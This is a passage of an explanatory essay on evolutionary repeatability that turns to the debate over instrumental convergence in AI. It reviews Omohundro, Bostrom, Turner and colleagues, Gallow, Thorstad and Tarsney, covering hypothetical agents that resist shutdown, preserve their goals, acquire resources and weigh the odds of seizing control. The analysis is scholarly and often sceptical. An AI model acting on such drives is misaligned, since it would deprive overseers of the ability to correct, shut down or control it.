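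Landscapes also change. A different temperature or drug dose can lower some peaks and raise others, which is why some biologists prefer the word "seascape". A population can even alter the landscape by adapting to it, as *Self-propelled evolution on regenerating landscapes* (2026) models. For example, bacteria that evolve to use one sugar more efficiently may leave less of it and so make other foods more valuable. Treating the landscape as fixed works best over periods too short for such changes to matter.

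### Eighteen orders out of 120

In a well-known experiment, Weinreich and colleagues (2006) tested how epistasis restricts the order of mutations. They studied five mutations in the *E. coli* gene for β-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down certain antibiotics. Together, the mutations give strong resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime. *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* describes how the team built all $2^5 = 32$ combinations and measured the resistance of each.

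Five mutations can occur in $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 120$ orders. *Antibiotics as selectors and accelerators of diversity in the mechanisms of resistance* reports that selection could favour every step in only 18 of them. All 120 would be possible under selection if each mutation always increased resistance, but only one of the five increased it in all 16 combinations of the other four.

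This result is evidence for predictability as much as for contingency. All 18 orders end with the same five mutations, so epistasis restricts the order in which they arise without changing the final genotype. In the three-mutation example, epistasis creates two possible endpoints. Epistasis can therefore make evolution more repeatable by closing off routes to one peak, or less repeatable by creating several peaks.

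The number of open routes is also a poor guide to how often populations take each one. *Fitness Trade-Offs in the Evolution of Dihydrofolate Reductase and Drug Resistance* simulated evolution on measured landscapes for a malaria parasite's drug resistance. The populations took 83 different routes, but the five most common accounted for about 80 percent of the runs. Three endpoints were possible, and the populations reached them in 88, 7 and 5 percent of the runs, so always predicting the most common one would have been right far more often than the number of routes suggests.

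Two features of the β-lactamase study affect how far its result generalizes. First, it counts only routes that use the fewest possible mutations and raise fitness at every step, which *Evolutionary Accessibility of Mutational Pathways* (Franke, Klözer and colleagues, 2011) calls accessible. Populations may also take steps that have no effect or acquire two mutations at once. Second, the study used five mutations chosen because they work well together. *Mutation choice biases the structure of empirical fitness landscapes* (Brooks, Desai and Carlson, 2026) found that, in most of its model landscapes, mutations taken from a successful line of adaptation make the landscape look misleadingly smooth, with fewer peaks and more open routes than a random set. A random set of five mutations might therefore have even fewer than 18 open orders.

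### Evolution restarted from ancient proteins

In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) compared the effects of chance with those of a much older history than bacterial experiments usually cover. They studied the BCL-2 proteins, which help control when animal cells die. Some bind two partners, BID and NOXA, while others bind only BID. The team inferred the sequences of extinct ancestral proteins from those of proteins in living animals, then chose four ancestors and two modern human proteins as starting points for experimental evolution.

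The researchers put the gene for each protein into a virus that infects bacteria. They had engineered the bacteria so that the virus could spread well only if its protein bound the right partner and did not bind the wrong one. Three of the proteins had to stop binding NOXA and the other three had to start. Each protein evolved in four replicates for four days, or about 100 rounds of viral reproduction.

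All 24 replicates evolved the required binding, but mostly through different changes. Of 100 new amino acids that exceeded a frequency of 5 percent in at least one replicate, 73 did so in only one. On average, two replicates that began with the same protein differed at 78 percent of their changes, compared with 92 percent for two that began with different proteins but faced the same selection.

Xie and colleagues separated chance from history using genetic variance, the probability that two randomly chosen copies differ at a variable site. They calculated it within single replicates ($V_r$), among replicates from the same starting protein ($V_g$) and among replicates from different starting proteins ($V_t$). The ratio $V_g/V_r$ measures chance and $V_t/V_g$ measures history. On average, chance increased the variance by 30 percent and history increased it by 80 percent. The effect of history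 grew with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins, while the effect of chance did not. For the most distant starting proteins, history roughly doubled the variance, an effect three times as large as that of chance.

Epistasis explains much of why evolving populations repeat or diverge. Researchers took the sets of mutations that had changed the binding of one protein and inserted them into other proteins that had faced the same selection. In 11 of 12 cases, the mutations did not have the same effect. The exception involved the two most closely related starting proteins.

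History could also determine whether a new function evolved at all. The team selected for binding to NOXA but not BID, a combination that never evolved in nature. Human MCL-1 evolved this binding readily. Two proteins that had evolved from human BCL-2 in the laboratory started with the same binding as MCL-1, but the viruses that carried them died out, so the measured binding did not predict which proteins could adapt.

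The sequence differences probably overstate the differences in how the proteins worked, because some of the counted changes may have spread by chance alongside useful ones. The only change that occurred in every replicate under one type of selection had no detectable effect on binding. Still, the swapped mutations show that many of the differences affected function.

### How predictions decay with distance

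*Epistasis and evolution* describes how Park and colleagues (2022) studied the effects of mutations over 700 million years of evolution in the part of steroid hormone receptors that binds DNA. They reconstructed ancestral versions of the protein and tested large numbers of mutations in each. Most effects changed gradually as the protein accumulated other changes, a pattern biologists call epistatic drift. As a result, a mutation's effect in an ancestor became an increasingly poor guide to its effect in the descendants.

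Changes of this kind can also make it hard for a protein to return to an earlier state. *Reverse evolution leads to genotypic incompatibility despite functional and active site convergence* describes an enzyme that researchers evolved to do a new job and then evolved back to its old one. The enzyme recovered its original function, but its genotype was incompatible with the original one. In a separate run, the researchers discarded every variant that had undone an earlier mutation. The old activity increased 70-fold over five rounds, then stopped improving well short of its original level.

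Predictions may lose accuracy faster for some proteins than for others. *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1* found that sequences from distant relatives of one resistance enzyme could partly predict which of its mutations interact. That would be impossible if these interactions changed completely with every few mutations. The finding is compatible with a loss of accuracy, since a prediction can get worse over time and still be better than a guess.

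Evolution would be much easier to predict if a mutation's benefit depended only on the organism's overall fitness. Some epistasis comes close to this, such as the diminishing returns Smith and colleagues found within strains. Batarseh, Batarseh and colleagues (2023), in *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress*, tested whether fitness alone is enough for prediction. They took ten strains of *E. coli* that had adapted to 42.2 °C, five through mutations in the gene *rpoB* and five through mutations in *rho*, and let them evolve at 19 °C for 1,000 generations.

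The *rho* and *rpoB* lines started with similar fitness at 19 °C. At the end, the *rho* lines were 6.4 percent fitter than the original ancestor, while the *rpoB* lines were only 1.0 percent fitter. The two groups had also adapted through mutations in different sets of genes. However, they had gained similar amounts of fitness relative to their own founders, so there is clearer evidence that history affected the mutations than that it affected the size of the improvement.

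### Some variants arise more often than others

Evolution can also repeat itself because mutation keeps supplying the same variants. Suppose that mutation D increases fitness by 5 percent and mutation E by only 2 percent, but E arises ten times as often. The probability that a new beneficial mutation escapes loss through drift is roughly twice its benefit, or 10 percent for D and 4 percent for E. If mutations are rare enough for one to spread before the next appears, the chance that E spreads first is

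$$\frac{10 \times 0.04}{10 \times 0.04 + 1 \times 0.10} = 0.8.$$

If D is harmful in organisms that already have E, about 80 percent of populations will settle on E, the worse solution. A biologist who saw only the outcomes might well conclude that E was the best solution available.

Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers changed the kinds of mutation that arose in *E. coli* by modifying the machinery that copies its DNA. Strains that produced normally rare kinds had access to a wider range of beneficial mutations. Strains that exaggerated the species' usual bias toward certain kinds had access to up to ten times fewer beneficial mutations. One plausible reason is that the species has already acquired many of the beneficial mutations that its usual bias produces.

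In other cases, a result recurs because few mutations can produce it. Xie and colleagues let human BCL-2 evolve without selection for or against binding to NOXA, then looked for copies that had gained this ability. Of the 12 they sequenced, 11 had the same mutation, which was also common when they selected for NOXA binding. The mutation could therefore recur without selection favouring it over many alternatives.

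The way genes produce an organism's form can create a similar bias. A strand of RNA folds into a shape that depends on its sequence, and many sequences fold into the same shape. If 10,000 sequences make one shape and only ten make a better one, most populations will find the common shape first. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* explored this with ten sets of rules for how RNA letters pair, including the natural set. For each set, the researchers simulated 1,000 populations on each of 200 random fitness landscapes. Under the natural rules and two of the alternatives, an average of more than 80 percent of populations reached the highest fitness. Fewer did so under the other sets, and the researchers attribute the variation to how common the highest peaks were relative to the local ones.

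Mutation can be strongly biased in ways unrelated to what organisms need. Biologists have repeatedly proposed that lower mutation rates protect important genes. According to the University of Bath's *No need to rewrite Darwin’s theory of evolution, study finds* (2026), Sofia Radrizzani and Laurence Hurst found no evidence for this in the largest collection yet of spontaneous mutations in *E. coli* and baker's yeast.

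### Population size

Chance has more influence in small populations. Take a population of $N$ bacteria in which a single cell acquires a mutation that changes fitness by a proportion $s$. In a standard model, the probability that the mutation eventually spreads to every member is

$$P = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}.$$

A mutation with no effect on fitness spreads with probability $1/N$, which makes a useful baseline.

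| Effect on fitness | Population of 100 | Population of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent benefit | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| No effect | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1 percent harm | 0.3% | practically zero |

In the small population, the beneficial mutation is only about seven times as likely to spread as the harmful one. In the large population, harmful mutations of this size almost never spread. Small populations are therefore more likely to diverge by chance, but drift can also carry them across a shallow fitness valley that would stop a larger population.

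Mutations also take longer to appear in smaller populations. Karkare and colleagues estimated that a mutation disabling *lacI* occurs in about 1.7 of every 10 million cells per generation. Their populations had an effective size of 33 million, so about six new mutants would arise each generation. In a population of 1,000, one would arise about every 6,000 generations. In simulations with 100,000 cells, the mutation spread completely in 91.5 percent of runs. It did so in only 12 of the 24 real populations, which were more than 300 times as large, so chance could not explain its absence from the rest.

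When many beneficial mutations are present at once, they compete, and the most beneficial one usually wins. This weakens the effect of mutational bias, because a rare but better mutation such as D will often be present when E starts to spread. This competition also makes the outcome more repeatable, though not necessarily better. In the landscape with two peaks, a large population would nearly always acquire A first and then climb to the lower peak. An even larger population might avoid the lower peak because it would contain a few cells with both B and C, which are fitter than cells with A alone.

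### Movement towards flat regions

Selection cannot favour one of two equally fit individuals over the other. Fachareldeen and Brenner (2026) argue in *PNAS* that a population whose possible states are all equally fit still generally does not wander among them at random. Such populations move steadily towards flatter parts of the fitness landscape, where mutations do less harm, as the Technion, their university, explains in *The Flat Side of Evolution*.

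A ridge of constant height, narrow at one end and broad at the other, shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be the position along the ridge and $y$ the distance from its crest, and let fitness be

$$f(x,y) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}k(x)\,y^2,$$

where $k(x)$ is larger where the sides fall away more steeply. Every point on the crest has a fitness of 1. But mutation keeps producing individuals slightly to either side. If their distances from the crest have variance $V$, the average fitness at position $x$ is $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}k(x)V$. With $V = 0.04$, this is 0.90 where $k = 5$ and 0.98 where $k = 1$. Lineages on the broad part leave more descendants, so the population shifts in that direction even though the crest is no higher there. Without variation around the crest, there would be no such shift.

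Fachareldeen and Brenner studied a simplified mathematical model of populations mutating and undergoing selection on smooth sets of equally fit states. Nield (2026) reports in *Evolution Might Not Be as Random as We Thought, New Study Finds* that they tested its predictions with simulations lasting hundreds of generations. The populations moved towards the flattest regions of the fitness landscape and became more robust to mutation, although the model did not separately reward robustness. The researchers attribute the effect to an interaction between the population's variation and the shape of the landscape.

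This result extends an older one. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* showed that in a network of equally fit genotypes connected by single mutations, populations concentrate on the genotypes with the most equally fit neighbours. This happens only when the population size times the mutation rate is much greater than one. When this product is much less than one, nearly all individuals have the same genotype at any given time, so selection has little variation to act on.

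A population can sometimes settle in a flat region of the fitness landscape even when there is a higher peak elsewhere. Suppose that one type of organism multiplies 1.10-fold per generation but all its mutants die, while another multiplies 1.05-fold and its mutants do equally well. If a proportion $u$ of offspring are mutants, the first type multiplies by only $1.10(1-u)$, which falls below 1.05 once $u$ exceeds about 4.5 percent. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". *Effective potential reveals evolutionary trajectories in complex fitness landscapes* (2019) found the same switch in a simulated rugged landscape, where the population centred on the highest peak at mutation rates up to 0.02 but not at higher ones. Peak height alone is therefore not enough to predict where a population will settle.

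Fachareldeen and Brenner's work is still theoretical. Nield reports that the next steps are to extend the basic models to more complex organisms and ecosystems and to variation recorded in the wild. Even if the models are right, they predict robustness rather than a particular genotype. A landscape may have many flat regions, and a population's history could still determine which one it reaches. Populations move slowly along a ridge, so the environment may also change before they have gone very far.

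Technion's account compares the finding to deep learning, where neural networks also tend to settle in flat regions, though the two outcomes may have different causes. In the evolutionary model in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (2025), populations settle in flat regions because individuals experience different conditions, and fitness varies least among the genotypes there.

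### When to expect repetition

Evolution is most likely to repeat when the fitness landscape has few peaks, the populations start from the same genotype or share the same inherited variants, useful mutations arise often, and selection is strong relative to drift. Arnold and colleagues' fruit flies met at least two of these conditions, since they inherited many of the same variants and faced strong selection on when to breed. Divergence is more likely when there are many peaks of similar height, the populations have long been separate, the necessary mutations are rare, or the populations are small.

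Strong selection makes populations with different histories converge on the same peak if the fitness landscape has only one. If there are several peaks, it keeps each population on the one it has already reached, because any move towards another would first reduce the population's fitness.

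## The argument for convergent instrumental goals

George McGhee predicted the shape a fast swimmer on Europa would have without knowing its ancestry, because physics allows few shapes that can swim fast. The argument for instrumental convergence has the same form. Its supporters reason that a few things are useful for almost any purpose, so we can predict some of what a capable agent will do without knowing its final goals.

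Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of the argument in *The basic AI drives*. His opening example, which Clark (2026) quotes in *The Veto Variable*, is a robot that plays chess. He argued that unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviours, because the robot cannot win games while it is switched off and will win more of them with more computing power. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected advanced AI systems of any design to have them by default, "unless explicitly counteracted".

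The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If so, we can't assume that a very intelligent machine would be kind, or even that it would care about anything we recognize. But certain intermediate goals would still be useful to it "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people have no drive to file tax returns even though filing them serves many purposes.

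### Bostrom's five goals

The most familiar of these goals is self-preservation. An agent whose final goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Software that can copy itself may be an exception, since it could lose any one copy without much harm to its goal.

An agent also has a reason to keep its final goals unchanged. A machine that wants paperclips will expect fewer of them if its goal changes. Bostrom lists several exceptions. For example, if others can inspect an agent's goals, it might adopt promise-keeping as a new final goal so that they will trust it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) rejects the argument on the grounds that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby neglect any goal it still has. This seems right about the agent after the change, but before the change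 it still has the old goal and can judge possible futures by how well they serve it.

Better thinking helps an agent choose better means to its goals, but thinking uses resources, and an agent with a reliable adviser may not need to do much of it. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials, again provided the gain outweighs the resources needed to develop the technology and learn to use it.

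The last goal on the list is acquiring resources. Bostrom argues that even a modest aim could have extreme consequences. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if getting resources takes no effort and the agent has no better use for them, it will keep going. The argument depends heavily on resources being this easy to get. Bostrom expects them to be for a superintelligence with advanced technology and no serious rivals. An agent with poor technology, or one whose competitors already hold everything within reach, might not find expansion worth the effort.

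Even when an agent has all these reasons, Bostrom thinks we can predict its instrumental goals but not the actions it will take to reach them. The thesis is therefore a coarse prediction, like the prediction that every LTEE population will become fitter.

### From useful to dangerous

Writers on the subject often move between three claims of very different strength:

- Resources, survival and the like would be useful for most final goals.
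- Most agents would have some reason to pursue them.
- Most agents would in fact pursue them at others' expense.

Bostrom infers from the usefulness of these goals that many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that this inference ignores the downsides of pursuing them. He says that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. He also imagines a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so any detour to gather resources would delay the delivery.

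An agent can also pursue something without pursuing it ruthlessly. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that he likes being paid every month but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that fears of human extinction or permanent disempowerment require a still stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would probably seek so much power that their success would be catastrophic for humanity. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* comes close to this claim. As quoted by Gallow, it outlines an argument that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine, although Bostrom presents much of the argument as speculative.

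### A theorem about most goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, express part of the thesis mathematically. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number for how much the agent values being there, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects the most reward. They ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

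For example, suppose a machine can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. Its goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run, so only where it ends up matters. There are $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. Shutdown has the highest value in six of them. In the other 18, or three quarters, one of the rooms has the highest value, so the machine should stay on.

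The proof of the general result relies on swapping values. In any order where shutdown is best, exchanging the values of shutdown and the first room makes the first room best. Different orders remain different after this swap, so staying on is best in at least as many orders as shutting down. In the example, the same swap works with each of the three rooms, so staying on is best in three times as many orders. The general theorem establishes only "at least as many", and the figure of three quarters comes from counting the orders in this example.

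With $k$ rooms instead of three, the share of orders that favour staying on is $k/(k+1)$. Turner and colleagues give the video game Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state. A player who survives can reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. With 1,000 equally accessible outcomes, the share would be 99.9 percent.

They also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state $s$,

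$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for the current state, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward the best policy would collect from there. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts the current reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, and the future counts almost as much as the present, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A choice of three rooms then has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

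Seeking power, under this definition, is not always best. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about agents that behave optimally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely do. How far ahead the agent looks also matters. An agent that cares only about its next reward gets no benefit from having three rooms to choose from later. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere, it is as likely to prefer one next state as another.

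The environment must also have a kind of symmetry, where the outcomes reachable through one choice include a copy of those reachable through the other. In the example, any room can stand in for shutdown because the machine can remain there for ever. In more realistic settings, irregular chance events can break this symmetry.

Finally, "most" is a count that weights every order of the values equally. Turner and colleagues note that some orders may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely but caution that the results do not prove that a superintelligent machine would seek power.

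### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and represents her desires by assigning a number to each way the world might turn out. He then draws the numbers at random, subject to three conditions: every world has the same expected value, values above and below the average are equally likely, and the value of one world is independent of the value of another.

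If Sia has only one choice to make, between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would give her vast resources and the other would destroy her. With three or more acts, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. An act that could lead to many worlds tends to have a middling expected value, because good and bad possibilities partly cancel out. An act with a certain result is therefore more likely to be the best or the worst available. If values follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 1 for a certain result and about 0.71 for an even chance of two. The bias can be mild. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 percent.

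He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and later choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. Keeping them gives her the better of two worlds, while changing them gives her a single third world. If the values of all three worlds come independently from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better with probability two-thirds. By similar reasoning, she tends to favour acts that allow more choices later, which is close to the result of Turner and colleagues.

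Gallow disagrees with Bostrom over what this last bias implies. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible choices, so under Gallow's assumptions a Sia who makes a complete plan and sticks to it will probably play. In this game the bias towards having more choices works against survival. The bias also doesn't clearly favour eliminating humans, because other agents tend to create more decisions for her. Gallow concludes that his three biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

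Gallow's results depend on how he randomly samples Sia's desires, and he identified this as the place to object. His assumption that each world's value is independent of the values of other worlds is doubtful. An agent that wants paperclips will value most worlds with many paperclips, and money or energy would help it reach many of them. In Gallow's model, the worlds that Sia could reach with more resources get their values separately from those she could reach without them. This removes much of the reason resources seem useful. Gallow asked his critics which distribution they would use instead. This is a fair question, and the orthogonality thesis alone is not enough to answer it.

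Clark tries to make an argument that does not depend on the distribution of goals. If an agent treats its goal as settled and needs time to achieve it, being shut down before it finishes makes success less likely. The agent therefore has an incentive to reduce the risk of shutdown, but Clark accepts that an incentive of unknown size is not enough to predict what the agent will do. The argument also does not cover agents that are unsure of their goals. Under some conditions, these agents would do better to defer to people who can correct them.

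### Objections to the count

Thorstad argues that even if most agents would avoid shutdown, this would not show that they would harm anyone. An agent might want to stay on, and to gain power in Turner and colleagues' sense, to save whales. To conclude that catastrophe would follow, one needs to know what the agent wants and what it would sacrifice to get it.

He also questions the count. Suppose that designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are three rooms outside it, the best of the twelve outcomes lies in Dreamland in three quarters of all orders. By the earlier reasoning, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland.

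The natural reply is that a sensible agent would see the nine states of Dreamland as much the same and would not value the place more for having nine of them. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but notes that it also undermines the original argument. If dividing shutdown into nine states should not change our prediction, the prediction cannot depend on the number of states a choice can lead to. Supporters of the thesis can still say that the outcomes open to a working machine differ in ways that would matter for many goals, whereas the states of Dreamland do not. That is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about which goals are likely, which counting states was supposed to make unnecessary.

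Thorstad's last objection is to arguments that swap an agent's values. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of possible orderings that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him much more likely to commit one, because the values he got from his upbringing were not a random draw from those orderings.

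Thorstad expects something similar of AI systems, since language models learn a good deal about human morality from their training data. As evidence, he reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused, in a hypothetical case, to give people tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would act. But Thorstad's main conclusion doesn't depend on this evidence, because he claims only that the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking fall short, not that it won't happen.

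### When power is worth seeking

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. His agents also have random goals, but he assumes less about those goals than Gallow does. He assumes that no outcome has an advantage over another beforehand, that no set of goals is impossible, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. He does not assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

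On these assumptions, if one position offers every option that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range of options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney thinks this supports the usual view that survival is a convergent instrumental goal. An agent that survives can normally produce roughly the same result as its destruction by doing nothing, and it has other options besides. He makes a similar argument for information and, more cautiously, for general-purpose resources such as money and energy.

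But real choices usually open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent will probably prefer. A version of his example has ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent, with the rest split equally among the other nine. The table shows the expected value of each position for two kinds of agent.

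| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

We can't tell which position gives an agent more useful power without knowing something about its goals. An agent that would accept every outcome but one wants protection from that outcome, while an agent that would accept only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it.

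This difficulty mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent would value that highly, and some would take large risks for it. Suppose that seizing power would give an agent its best outcome, worth 1, and that a failed attempt would be worth 0. If the agent expects 0.4 from leaving things as they are, it gains on average from an attempt whose chance of failure is below 60 percent. If it expects 0.95, the chance of failure must be below 5 percent. Tarsney therefore thinks that the thesis could be very informative about a machine with a real opportunity to take control of the world, and much less so about one among many competitors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

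He also leaves open whether an agent that gains power must take it from others. For example, if friends will all accept any pizza topping that one of them suggests, each has complete power over the topping. If they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person's power limits another's.

### Possible goals and trained goals

Tarsney uses random goals to represent our ignorance of the goals real AI systems will have, and does not claim that those goals will be random or close to it. The theorem of Turner and colleagues likewise counts across the goals an agent might have. Neither approach shows which goals a training process produces.

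The difference could easily reverse the result. In the example with shutdown and three rooms, six orders favour shutdown and 18 favour staying on. Suppose that training makes each of the six orders ten times as likely as each of the others. The probability that the machine prefers shutdown is then

$$\frac{10 \times 6}{10 \times 6 + 18} \approx 0.77,$$

although three quarters of the possible orders still favour staying on. Training could also push the other way, for instance if developers reward systems for finishing long tasks that they can complete only by continuing to run. Biologists face the same problem when they count evolutionary routes, because populations may take a few of the open routes far more often than the rest, as in the malaria parasite simulations.

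Krakovna and Kramar (2023) moved the theory closer to real systems. As Clark describes their work, they consider only goals compatible with an agent's training and argue that an agent that learns one of these is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This restriction rules out goals that would have led to poor performance during training, but many goals can produce the same good performance. To predict which of them a system will have, we would need to know how often training leads to each.

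## What evolution can and cannot show about the goals of machines

All twelve LTEE populations grew on the same small supply of glucose, and the experiment measured how far they would diverge by chance. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a machine that wants paperclips and another that wants to save whales will both seek money, electricity and continued operation, even though their final goals differ. Replay experiments such as the LTEE vary history but keep the objective fixed, so even a perfectly repeatable result would be weak evidence about agents with different final goals.

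Replays of evolution bear more directly on whether training the same system many times towards the same objective would produce the same goals each time.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| The LTEE | Ancestor and environment | Chance mutations |
| The maltose experiment | New environment | Earlier history |
| Training one kind of network repeatedly | Objective and data | Starting weights and order of the data |
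| Instrumental convergence | The world in which the agents act | Final goals |

The closest natural evidence for instrumental convergence is traits that recur across very different ways of life. A hawk, an oak and a soil bacterium live very differently, but all three sense their surroundings and store energy. Plants detect light with proteins unlike those in animal eyes. The hawk stores fat, the oak puts starch in its acorns, and many bacteria keep granules of a plastic-like polymer. Movement is less general, since the hawk and many bacteria travel in search of food while the oak stays put. Even very widespread traits have exceptions, such as tapeworms, which have no gut.

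However, a way of life differs from a final goal, and natural selection shaped the hawk, the oak and the bacterium by the same standard, the number of descendants they left. Animal breeding comes closer to changing that standard, because people select for wool, milk or speed instead. Farmers have bred commercial turkeys for so much breast muscle that the birds can barely fly and cannot mate unaided, so farm workers inseminate the hens. Flying and mating are among the most useful abilities a wild bird has, but turkeys largely lost them once people selected for something else and did the necessary work for them.

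### Sharks, dolphins and trees

*Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) proposes using convergent evolution in nature to predict what advanced AI will be like. Its main example is the shark and the dolphin. Sharks are fish and dolphins are mammals whose ancestors walked on land, but both evolved the smooth, tapered body that McGhee expects of any large, fast swimmer.

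McGhee predicted the shape from physics, and Kulveit and Hadshar work in the other direction. They imagine alien scientists from another universe who have digital models of our animals and part of their family tree but know nothing of our physics. By asking why distantly related animals look alike, the aliens could probably learn a good deal about water. We are in a similar position with intelligence, for which we have no theory comparable to hydrodynamics. Convergences in nature might therefore reveal selection pressures that also act on machines. Kulveit and Hadshar's candidates are multicellular bodies, agency, intelligence and, much more speculatively, sentience.

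Animals and computers are made of different materials, which is an obvious objection to using evolution to predict the goals of machines. Kulveit and Hadshar reply that evolution also explored ways to process information and control behaviour, and that what it found there may apply to other materials. A torpedo supports their reply, since it is tapered like many swimming vertebrates but has no vertebrate ancestors.

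The aliens could easily go wrong, though. Sharks and dolphins both have backbones, so the aliens might conclude that fast swimming requires one, when both animals inherited theirs from a common ancestor. Ancestry also explains why sharks beat their tails from side to side and dolphins up and down, since dolphins descend from land mammals, whose spines bend up and down when they run. To use the same method on goals, we would need to know which pressures act on machines the way water acts on torpedoes. Scarcity of energy might be one, though competition for mates presumably is not.

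Kulveit and Hadshar compare a convergent trait to the bottom of a basin. Only lineages inside the basin tend to move towards the bottom. The basin for the shark's shape seems to include only animals with backbones, since squid and lobsters hunt in the same seas and look quite different. Kulveit and Hadshar warn that some traits that AI researchers assume to be convergent may have basins that do not extend to AI, or that the pressure towards them may be weak.

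A companion essay from the same research circle develops this point with trees. Earth has about three trillion trees because many kinds of plants became trees independently, not because the descendants of a single ancestral tree spread everywhere. But all of those plants were vascular, meaning they had tissue for carrying water and sugars, and that tissue apparently evolved only once, more than 400 million years ago. Mosses, which lack it, have never produced a tree.

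The essay therefore examines what a trait is contingent on, rather than classifying it as either convergent or contingent. The answer depends on how one defines the trait. If a tree is any tall, long-lived woody plant with a trunk, trees depend on vascular tissue. If a tree must also have growth rings, which tree ferns and dragon trees lack, the essay traces trees to a later group, the seed plants. If any tall organism that lives on sunlight counts, even vascular tissue may be unnecessary. Giant fungi up to eight metres tall stood on land before trees did, and in the essay's hypothetical example, mosses grow on something similar.

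The weakest step in the essay's argument is the inference from the single origin of vascular plants that they could easily never have evolved. An apparent single origin is weak evidence for this, as it is for other ancient innovations. The distribution of trees is good evidence that trees depend on vascular tissue, but it doesn't show how likely vascular tissue was to evolve.

### What self-preservation in a machine depends on

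The same question applies to a machine that resists shutdown. If it resists because shutdown would interfere with its final goal, at least four things must be true:

- Its goal takes time, so that an early shutdown would make success less likely.
- It represents itself as something that people can switch off.
- It can do something to prevent this.
- Preventing it is worth more to the machine than whatever it would lose by resisting, such as the cooperation of the people who run it.

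Omohundro's chess robot would have to meet all four conditions, but ordinary chess programs do not. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, note that such a program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without any representation of its own power supply. A machine can therefore be skilled at a task without trying to preserve itself, even if more time and computing power would improve its performance.

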